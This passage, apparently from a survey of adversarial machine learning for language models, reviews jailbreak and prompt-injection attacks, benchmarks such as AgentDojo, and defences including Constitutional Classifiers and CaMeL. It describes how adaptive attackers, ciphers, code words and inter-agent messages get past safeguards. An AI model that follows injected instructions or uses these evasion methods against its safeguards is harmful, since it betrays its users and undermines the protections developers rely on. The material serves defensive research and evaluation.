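C(x) is the set of inputs that the attacker can use in place of x, and d measures how much the output changes. For an image classifier, C(x) might contain every picture within 8 levels of the original, and d is 1 if the label changes and 0 if it doesn't.

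Jailbreaks have no obvious C(x). Attacks on image classifiers have a perturbation budget because the right answer depends on the picture, and a large change to the picture could change that answer. But a developer wants a language model never to give bomb instructions, whatever the user writes, so there is no original input that the attack must stay close to. There is also no agreed d, because people disagree about which answers are harmful.

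Text is also harder to search than images. An attacker can change a pixel's value slightly, but can't make a similarly small change to a word. Replacing one token with another is a large change, so the gradient predicts its effect poorly. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ different strings of 20 tokens.

### The first optimised attacks

In June 2023, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues reported in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* that existing text attacks had little success in making chat models produce harmful text. This could mean that the models were robust or that the attacks were too weak. To find out which, they searched a limited set of inputs by brute force until they found one that worked, then checked whether the attacks could find a working input in the same set. If an attack fails this test, its failure against a model is little evidence that the model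 is robust. The same is true when a gradient attack fails against a defence that masks gradients.

A month later, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a stronger attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). GCG uses the gradient only to shortlist token replacements, then tries them on the model and keeps the best. Attacks optimised on open models also worked on the largest proprietary ones. According to Schwinn and colleagues, some of those models resisted the attack soon afterwards, but outsiders couldn't tell whether the models had become more robust or their developers had added a filter.

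Gradients have since proved less useful for attacking language models than for attacking image models. Hofer and colleagues compared GCG, a gradient-based attack, with TAP, in which one language model writes attacks and another scores the results. Against agents using a small open model, TAP succeeded 45.2% of the time and GCG 24.1%, even though only GCG had access to the model's weights. Attacks optimised on small open models failed to transfer to GPT-5. Even when it queried GPT-5 directly, TAP succeeded only about 5% of the time.

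### AgentDojo

Researchers can measure prompt injection more objectively than jailbreaks, because the attacker usually wants the agent to take a particular action. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether the agent takes it in a simulated office, Slack workspace, travel agency and bank, each with ordinary tasks for the agent and goals for the attacker. The office has 40 tasks and six goals. Pairing each task with each goal gives 240 combinations there and 629 across all four settings.

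In one test case, the user asks how many appointments they have today, while the attacker wants the agent to email out a security code. The attacker's text appears where an outsider could plausibly have put it. After the agent finishes, ordinary code checks the simulated mailbox to see whether the email was sent. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because an injection that works on the agent might also work on the judge.

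They also let researchers add adaptive attacks to the test, but developers often relied on the fixed attacks that came with it.

### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

In October 2025 Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, re-tested twelve defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Tramèr, who had led the 2020 study of image defences, was also on the team. The defences were of four kinds:

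| Kind | Defences | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Mark the trusted text, repeat the user's request after the untrusted text, or add wording optimised to prevent harmful answers |
| Training | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | Train the model on examples of attacks |
| Filtering | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | Have a separate detector look for attacks |
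| Secret checks | Data Sentinel, MELON | Run a hidden test that an injection should disturb |

The attackers all worked in a loop, proposing an input, scoring the result, keeping the best attempts and improving on them. The team used four kinds of attacker:

1. A gradient attack, GCG, which takes about 256,000 queries to optimise a string of 20 tokens. The team used it only on RPO.
2. A language model trained by reinforcement learning. It had five tries at each attack, seeing the reply and a score each time, and training then adjusted its weights towards what had worked.
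3. A search in which one language model rewrote promising attempts and another scored them from 1 to 10, with up to 800 queries per test.
4. People, in a contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes.

The reinforcement-learning attacker succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. The gradient attack succeeded 96% of the time against RPO. Against Data Sentinel, the attacker made the model do a different task from the one assigned, about as accurately as if there were no defence.

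The team ran the search on 80 AgentDojo combinations. In this table, the first three columns of figures are for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attack succeeds | Search succeeds | Search succeeds on GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
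| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |

MetaSecAlign, a model with its own built-in defence, had reported a 2% attack success rate on AgentDojo. The search raised this to 96%.

Results from a fixed attack can be misleading. With no added defence, GPT-5 Mini resisted the fixed attack every time, but the search succeeded in 75% of tests. GPT-5 Mini was still harder to attack than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Spotlighting seems to have helped protect it. PIGuard was the most resistant defence on Gemini, but with it the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks, down from 74%, so some of that resistance may come from blocking legitimate material.

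The MELON defence runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent takes the same action both times, the instruction probably came from the document and not the user. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search attack succeeded against MELON 76% of the time with no information about the defence, and 95% of the time with a description of how it works.

At least one person beat each challenge in the contest. Of the 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both people and the search attempted, people collectively succeeded on all of them and the search on 69%. This comparison favours people, because up to several hundred of them tried each combination while the search ran once. The best individual succeeded on 75%, and the two others who attempted all 29 did worse than the search.

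Nasr and colleagues did not test designs that fix an agent's plan before it reads untrusted text. They chose the twelve defences to cover different techniques, so, as with the thirteen image defences of 2020, the results don't give a failure rate for the whole field. But they do show that the old mistakes had come back:

| | Image classifiers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Usual limit on the attacker | A small change to each pixel | Where the text goes, but not what it says |
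| What counts as success | A wrong label | A harmful answer or an unwanted action |
| Best attacks | Mostly gradients | Search, reinforcement learning and people |
| Attacks made on a substitute model | Often transfer | Transferred in 2023, but not from small open models to GPT-5 |
| Common flaw in tests of defences | A badly designed adaptive attack | No adaptive attack at all |
| Result of re-testing | 30 of 32 weaker than reported | None of 12 robust |

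Nasr and colleagues thought that adaptive testing of language-model defences was worse than it had been for image defences a decade earlier.

### Judging success with language models

Jailbreak research has no equivalent of AgentDojo's mailbox check for whether an attack succeeded. Early papers searched the reply for refusals. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2023) followed Zou and colleagues in counting an attack as successful if the reply contained none of a list of phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "illegal". A nonsensical reply without those phrases would count as a success, and a dangerous answer that included the word "illegal" would count as a refusal.

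Researchers then switched to language models as judges. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested these judges on replies from four open models under several kinds of attack. One automated judge had flagged 6,642 replies as harmful, but people rated only 1,437 (22%) as harmful. Four other judges did only slightly better than chance on average. Judges are probably more accurate overall, because the sample leaves out outright refusals, which are much easier to judge, but researchers count flagged replies like these as successful attacks.

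Attacks that make many attempts benefit most from a judge's errors. Suppose a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000. An attack that collects 10,000 replies to the same request will produce about ten false successes, even if the model never gives a harmful answer.

Unreliable judges are a new problem for the field. For images, measured robust accuracy is a reliable upper bound on true robust accuracy. But an unreliable judge can make a language model look more or less robust than it is, so the measured figure isn't a bound in either direction.

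### Is the field making any progress?

Rando, Zhang and colleagues, including Carlini and Tramèr, argue in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (ICML 2026) that the problems have become harder in three ways.

Attacks on language models are harder to define than earlier ones, because attackers can write anything and sometimes retrain the model, and because "harmful" has no formal meaning. For example, it isn't clear whether attackers achieve anything by getting a model to repeat harmful text they supplied.

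Adversarial inputs to language models are a harder problem to solve than those to image classifiers, because people still find inputs that automated attacks miss. Developers therefore can't reliably generate the worst-case input and train against it the way Mądry's group did with images.

Language models are also harder to evaluate. A model that refuses every request is safe but useless, so researchers also have to measure usefulness across an open-ended range of tasks. A defence whose filter is similar to the judge used to score attacks can get an almost perfect score without stopping the attacks that the judge misses. Companies also change their models without notice, which makes results hard to reproduce.

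One of the four objections Rando and colleagues discuss is that researchers are at last studying real security problems. Researchers could have invented limits on changes to text, like those on changes to pixels, but they chose to address realistic attackers. This choice answers much of Gilmer and colleagues' 2018 criticism, but it left researchers without a simple way to compare defences.

Another objection is that forbidding an output may be easier than classifying everything correctly. An image classifier has to label guacamole correctly and never label a cat as guacamole, while a language model only has to avoid giving bomb instructions in any context. Rando and colleagues reply that the same knowledge can take many forms. An attacker can split a dangerous question into harmless-looking ones, as a group including Papernot had pointed out in 2024.

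Others argue that combining several imperfect safeguards may make failures rare enough. Rando and colleagues accept that such safeguards have helped users, but worry that complicated and secret systems prevent thorough testing.

The last objection is that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues agree that this may be true of typical attacks, but they see little improvement against the worst attacks, which matter more as models become more capable.

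### Simpler goals

Both position papers recommend studying narrower problems. For example, Schwinn and colleagues suggest testing whether an attacker can make a model use slurs, which software can detect far more easily than harm in general. They also suggest training a model to withhold a key unless the input contains a secret trigger. Researchers would then know that a successful attack exists, so failing to find one would show that their attack method is weak, and nobody would have to judge the model's answers. They also want more work on open models and public leaderboards like the one for images.

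Researchers risk repeating what happened with small pixel changes and improving a score that real attackers can ignore. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge this risk, noting that people found they could jailbreak most leading models by rewriting a request in the past tense, a weakness that automated attacks had missed.

They also predicted that few outsiders would re-test defences for language models, because re-testing costs too much. Nasr and colleagues re-tested twelve of them within eight months, but their team included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A typical university group would struggle to do the same.

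### Certified defences for text

Some researchers have tried to adapt randomised smoothing to text. SmoothLLM, from 2023, makes N copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and follows the majority of the model's replies. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) states its guarantee formally. If each altered copy resists the attack with probability α, the probability that the defence holds is:

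Σ C(N, t) × αᵗ × (1 − α)^(N−t), summing over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With 11 copies, the defence holds 98.8% of the time if α is 0.8 but only 25% if α is 0.4.

The proof's calculation of α assumes that an attack stops working once at least k of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) reports that this rarely holds in practice, because success rates fall gradually as more characters change. It proposes a weaker assumption based on measurements of known attacks, which gives more realistic figures but no assurance about new attacks. Cohen and colleagues' proof for images limited the size of the attacker's change but assumed nothing about how the attacker chose it.

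In *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead assume that the attacker can change only a limited number of tokens. Their method reduced the success rate of gradient attacks on Llama 3 from 84.2% to 1.2%. But the proof doesn't hold beyond that limit, which someone who writes the whole request can easily exceed.

### Have any defences of 2026 survived?

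Developers have started to test their own defences more rigorously. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026), for example, trained a separate attacker against each defended model. But outside researchers have kept finding weaknesses. *PISmith* (Yin, Geng et al., 2026) trained an attacker by reinforcement learning and found leading prompt-injection defences still vulnerable across 13 benchmarks.

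*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defensive set-ups by trying to extract secrets from a model. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that worked was ordinary code that checked the model's replies, with no leaks in 15,000 attacks. Code can recognise a known secret much more easily than harmful advice, so this approach may not work as well against jailbreaks.

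OpenAI has come closest to Mądry's method. MetaSecAlign and similar defences trained models on attacks prepared in advance. In *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), the attacker is instead a language model that learns alongside the defending models. It can alter one document or a few files that a defender reads, and is rewarded if the defender follows its instructions. The defender is rewarded for resisting the attack and finishing its original task. In controlled experiments, this produced more robust defenders than training against an attacker that didn't learn.

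OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. GPT-Red succeeded in less than 4% of its attempts against the new model in an exercise based on a public contest, with scenarios outside the training set. GPT-5.6 also resisted all the attacks that people had written for the contest. These results are encouraging, but GPT-Red had also supplied the attacks used in training, and the contestants had written theirs for older models. Wallace and colleagues call robustness "far from solved".

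The contest, run by the company Gray Swan, drew 464 participants, who made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants broke every model. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even at 0.5%, an attacker who made 500 attempts would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent. However, contestants knew more about the agent's task than most real attackers would.

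By autumn 2026 recent Gemini models and some Claude models gave in to less than 1% of attacks transferred from the contest. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, tested whether this meant that Google had solved the problem. They used 16 cooperating agents, which shared notes and could make up to 320 queries between them in each of 100 scenarios. The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which a model resisted every attempt:

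| Defending model | Weaker attacker (Gemini 3.6 Flash), 150 queries | Stronger attacker (Gemini 4 Argon), 150 queries | Stronger attacker, all 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 (open model) | 9% | 5% | 1% |

The weaker attacker never beat Gemini 4 Argon, but a stronger attacker with more queries beat it in a third of the scenarios. These percentages are therefore only upper bounds on robustness, like robust accuracy for images.

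The table also suggests that Rando and colleagues' title goes too far, at least for prompt injection. Against the same attacker with the same number of queries, resistance rose from 1% for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 66% for Gemini 4 Argon, with ordinary code used to check whether each attack succeeded. The best models now resist far more of the adaptive attacks in these tests, though no defence inside a model has yet stopped all of them.

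Kurakin and colleagues used harmless hidden instructions, such as telling the agent to record someone's blood pressure during an unrelated task. A model might have been less likely to follow a harmful instruction. They also switched off the protections that Google puts around its models, so the table shows results for the models without them.

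## 2024 to 2026: protections built around language models

Attacks on a model sometimes succeed, so developers put protections around it, like those that Google switched off for its tests. Some block dangerous requests and replies. Others restrict what an agent can do after it has read text that an attacker may have written. OpenAI, for example, says it combines refusals learned in training, classifiers around the model, and detection after the fact to counter people who misuse its models for hacking.

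### Classifiers that check requests and replies

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, aimed to stop universal jailbreaks, single strategies that make a model answer nearly every dangerous question in a field such as chemical weapons. Universal jailbreaks matter because someone without expertise needs many correct answers in a row to make such a weapon, and a less reliable jailbreak would probably fail at some step. For example, a jailbreak that gets a detailed answer 60% of the time would get all the answers for a ten-step process only 0.6% of the time, if the steps are independent.

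The team at Anthropic built two classifiers, both of them language models, in five steps:

1. Write a "constitution" that lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Explaining the properties of household chemicals is permitted, for example, while purifying restricted chemicals is forbidden.
2. Have a model without safety training write questions of each kind, with harmful and harmless answers.
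3. Translate and reword these examples, and rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks.
4. Have a language model invent further attacks from descriptions of known techniques.
5. Train the classifiers on all of this, together with a large pool of ordinary harmless text.

The first classifier checks the user's input. The second checks the reply as the model writes it, estimating after every token how likely the complete reply is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system cuts the reply off.

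Anthropic tested a prototype by recruiting people through HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay for reports of security flaws. Over two months, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for a reward of up to $15,000. They could only send queries to the system. To help them adapt their attacks, Anthropic told them how it was set up and which of the answers they obtained were detailed enough to count. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give.

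However, the prototype was far too strict to sell because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. The team traced one apparent universal jailbreak to a programming error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged a reply. Evtimov and colleagues had found the same kind of weakness in 2020 in the ordinary code around a product's models.

Sharma and colleagues then trained smaller classifiers for chemical weapons alone, with many more examples of permitted content. Of 10,000 generated jailbreak attempts, 86% succeeded against Claude without classifiers and 4.4% succeeded with them. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7% more compute. Some attempts were of a type meant to evade classifiers, but the set was fixed, so none adapted to this system's responses. The team had also used its jailbreak data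 to choose the blocking thresholds, which may make the 4.4% figure slightly too low.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post on Anthropic's website, describes a public challenge in February 2025 in which people adapted their attacks. About 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours on eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One had a universal jailbreak, and another had one that Anthropic considered borderline. Successful attackers used ciphers, role play and innocent words as code for chemical names.

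Anthropic reasonably points out that real attackers would have a harder time, although they would also have more than a week. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was good enough, while someone trying to make a poison would have to test the recipe. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in a product it could update them and investigate users who keep triggering them.

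### The 2026 version

The first classifiers judged requests and replies separately, and attackers learned to exploit this. They could scatter a question across the functions of a computer program and ask the model to reassemble and answer it, or ask for a reply in code words that looks harmless to anyone who hasn't seen the request. Such disguises make the model less capable. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested two of them on difficult science questions, and Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. They worried that attackers would find disguises that weaken the model less.

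Their new "exchange" classifier judges the reply together with the request. It is expensive to run on everything, so the final system first uses a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the numbers that Claude computes internally as it writes. In an example based on an open model, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. Only when the probe's score is high does the system run the exchange classifier too, and it then combines their scores:

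final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

For example, if the system blocks replies with a combined score above zero, a probe score of 2 (suggesting harm) and a classifier score of −3 (suggesting safety) give (0.55 × 2) + (0.45 × −3) = −0.25, so the reply continues. About 5.5% of traffic reaches this second stage.

Testers again tried to break each version. The table counts a flaw as serious if an attack obtained at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers on more than five of eight questions:

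| Version | Attempts by testers | Serious flaws | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost (first version = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then exchange classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

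The last version is clearly cheaper, adding only about 1% to the cost of running a model, according to Anthropic. The gain in robustness is less certain because it rests on so few flaws. If the last version had serious flaws at the same rate as the first, testers would have found about four on average in 198,000 attempts, but about 12% of the time they would have found one or none by chance.

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last version without finding a universal jailbreak. They found none in the third version either, but Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that experts outside the paid programme found one, with substantial effort and automated tools. The last version may also have universal jailbreaks that its testers missed.

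### CaMeL and one e-mail request

Classifiers can fail against any attack they don't recognise. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) argues that "99% is a failing grade" in security, because an attacker's job is to find the remaining 1%. He was writing about CaMeL, an agent design that Edoardo Debenedetti and others, including Carlini and Tramèr, had just published in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*. They had helped to break many defences that relied on a model's judgement, and CaMeL leaves security decisions to ordinary code.

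CaMeL uses two language models. The planning model sees the user's request but never any outside material. The quarantined model handles outside material but can't use any tools. Willison had proposed this separation in 2023. Suppose a user asks the agent to find Bob's address in the latest e-mail and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting:

1. The planning model writes a short program: fetch the latest e-mail, have the quarantined model extract Bob's address, and send a reminder to that address.
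2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the e-mail and tags it as coming from an outside source.
3. The quarantined model goes through the e-mail and returns something in the form of an address. The planning model never sees it.
4. The interpreter gives the address the same tag as the e-mail, because one came from the other.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks its policy for outgoing mail. If the address is a known, trusted one, the reminder goes out. Otherwise, the user has to approve it.

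Suppose the e-mail contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. The instruction has no effect, because the program has no step for forwarding mail and the quarantined model can't add one. A cleverer attacker could write that Bob's address has changed, and the quarantined model may then return the attacker's address. This would have defeated Willison's original design, but CaMeL catches it at step 5 unless the user approves the unfamiliar address without checking it.

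Some harm is still possible. If the user asks the agent to e-mail today's schedule to a manager, text hidden in a calendar entry can't change the recipient, but it can change the contents of the message.

### How many tasks CaMeL leaves an agent able to do

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that agents using CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that two injections succeeded in the original evaluation. In one, the user had told the agent to follow a document's instructions for making a payment, a case outside CaMeL's stated guarantees. In the other, the agent only quoted a hotel review, and the benchmark's text check counted the quotation as a successful attack.

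Other researchers have since run CaMeL and found it just as secure but less useful. In *SecureClaw* (2026), none of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. CaMeL may not have performed at its best, because the researchers were comparing it with their own system, which completed 59, and had to adapt its code to their set-up. *The LLMbda Calculus* also reports a sharp drop in usefulness. It found that 138 of 141 attacks of one kind succeeded on one model when the policy checks were off and none did when they were on, so keeping the two models apart is evidently not enough to stop such attacks.

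These tests used AgentDojo's fixed attacks. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against an adaptive attacker, a language model that was given each injection's success rate and rewrote the injection over six rounds. The attacker wasn't told which defence was in use. When the PIGuard filter protected GPT-4o-mini, the fixed attack succeeded 0% of the time and the adaptive attacker 28%. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, which makes sense because rewording an injection doesn't change where it came from. But on four of the five models, CaMeL also reduced the number of harmless tasks completed more than any other defence did.

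Ma and colleagues found that some designs interfered less with harmless tasks. Progent, which limits the agent to actions that fit the user's request, reduced the share of harmless tasks completed by at most seven percentage points. On GPT-4o-mini, the adaptive attacker still bypassed it 7.7% of the time.

Vague requests are the hardest to protect. If a user asks an agent to do everything on a to-do list stored on a web page, anyone who can edit that page can choose what the agent does. With three of the filters on GPT-4o-mini, the adaptive attacker succeeded in 46% to 54% of such cases. A plan written in advance doesn't solve this, because the planning model writes it without seeing the list. In one test for *The LLMbda Calculus*, a user asked the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely, and the planning model wrote a program that would carry out any instructions in the file. With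 the policy checks off, this let an attacker bypass the separation altogether.

### When agents talk to each other

Many companies now use several agents that delegate work to one another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) shows how this delegation can defeat CaMeL even when every agent uses it. In the paper's test system, a user asked for a summary of some job applications to be sent to Julie. The main agent got the applications from a database agent and sent a third agent a message containing the summary, which included a hidden instruction. The third agent treated the whole message as its user's request, so its planning model received the instruction and e-mailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

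One defence sent instructions and data between agents through separate channels. Across five models, fixed attacks succeeded an average of 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used it and 0% with the separate channels. The researchers ran CaMeL without its policies, so they measured only whether an attacker could change an agent's plan.

More capable models seem to lose less from the restrictions. On a second benchmark, in which agents carry out professional tasks, CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. If this trend continues, the main practical objection to CaMeL will weaken.

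Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) note in *CaMeLoT* that CaMeL checks one action at a time, so it can't easily enforce a rule about the whole job, such as requiring the agent to eventually close every security ticket it opens. They add a step that checks the complete plan before it runs. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to agents that work from screenshots. The planning model has to write branches for screens it hasn't seen, and the system checks for signs of attack each time it interprets a screen. Someone also has to write and maintain CaMeL's policies, and users who see too many approval requests start to approve them all.

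Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, suggest limiting what agents can do. For instance, an agent that collects this month's invoices could use a separate model to check each file, and allow that model to answer only whether the file is an invoice. A malicious file could still be included by mistake, but it couldn't make the agent send out other files. The researchers doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current kinds of language models.

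### More computation at answer time

Developers can also try to make a model more robust by letting it reason for longer before it answers. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this on OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, without any adversarial training, in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. In many of their tests, the share of successful attacks fell towards zero as the models spent more computation on reasoning, but there were important exceptions. The researchers also explored new attacks aimed at reasoning models.

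Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found a similar benefit in smaller open models such as DeepSeek R1, but only when the attacker couldn't see the reasoning. When the reasoning was visible, more of it consistently made the models less robust, because longer reasoning has more chances to include something harmful. If each step had a 0.1% chance of containing harmful content, the chance that at least one step did would be about 10% over 100 steps and 63% over 1,000.

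*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning helps most in models that are already fairly robust, and that even light training on attacked data increases the benefit. Longer reasoning therefore seems to supplement adversarial training rather than replace it.

### What developers reported in 2026

Developers now publish attack success rates in system cards, the reports they release with new models. The rates vary widely with what the model is doing. According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives 0% after 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them, a reduction of about a quarter.

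Later models did better in coding. According to the June card for Claude Fable 5, cited by the consultancy Digital Applied (2026), adaptive attackers with 200 attempts per scenario had a success rate of 0.41% against that model and 2.09% against Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic also says that Mythos 5, a version of the same model with different safeguards, achieved the best result so far on an outside prompt-injection benchmark run by Gray Swan. Neither result shows how the model would do with a graphical interface, where Opus 4.6 had been much weaker.

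OpenAI's models show a similar contrast. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that few injections worked on GPT-5.6 when they came directly through the chat, but more did when they came through tools and outside content, the route real attackers are more likely to use.

Google described its earlier efforts in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). Its swarm tests of Gemini 4 Argon used adaptive attackers and are probably the most demanding published for a model of autumn 2026.

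Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 covers one model released with two levels of safeguards, so a robustness figure means little without knowing which safeguards were in place. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) warns that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability. The warning is about alignment tests, but it also applies to tests against attackers.

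No developer claims to have solved prompt injection or jailbreaks. CaMeL's designers wrote in their paper that prompt injections "are not fully solved", as Willison quotes. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that no AI system on the market had perfectly robust defences against jailbreaks.

### Secrecy and the attacker's costs

Rando and colleagues objected that complicated, secret systems prevent thorough testing, and Constitutional Classifiers are a good example. Sharma and colleagues left some details out of their paper to protect the system. Anthropic selected the testers for its paid programme, wrote the questions and decided which answers counted. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have attacked versions of the newer system, but researchers in general can't get the classifiers to test at their own pace.

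When a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs came from other models and that the rest contained only general information that was already public, according to SecurityWeek. The company may well be right, but such disputes are hard to settle because outsiders don't have the usage records.

Defenders of such systems can reply, as Evtimov and colleagues argued in 2020, that an attack only has to take more effort than it is worth. Classifiers do make attacks harder. In Cunningham and colleagues' comparison, testers took an average of 27 hours to find each universal jailbreak for the first version, and 100 hours to find the only one for the exchange classifier. A company can make attacks harder still by watching for accounts that repeatedly trigger its classifiers, much as query monitors do for image models.

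This is a good reason to use classifiers, though the argument is weaker for jailbreaks than for spam. A spammer has to keep paying for accounts and messages, but someone who finds a universal jailbreak can publish it for others to use for free until the company blocks it. Even 100 hours isn't much for a group that seriously wants a chemical weapon. Automated tools had already helped experts break one version, and better AI agents will probably make such searches easier.

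Companies could also make attacks harder while keeping less secret than they do now. CaMeL's designers released their code, and other teams have used it to show that the agent may complete far fewer tasks than first reported and that injections can pass between agents. Nobody outside Anthropic can test its classifiers in the same way. The company could keep the weights and thresholds secret, as Google did with the key for Gmail's file classifier, and still let independent teams run adaptive attacks and publish every result.
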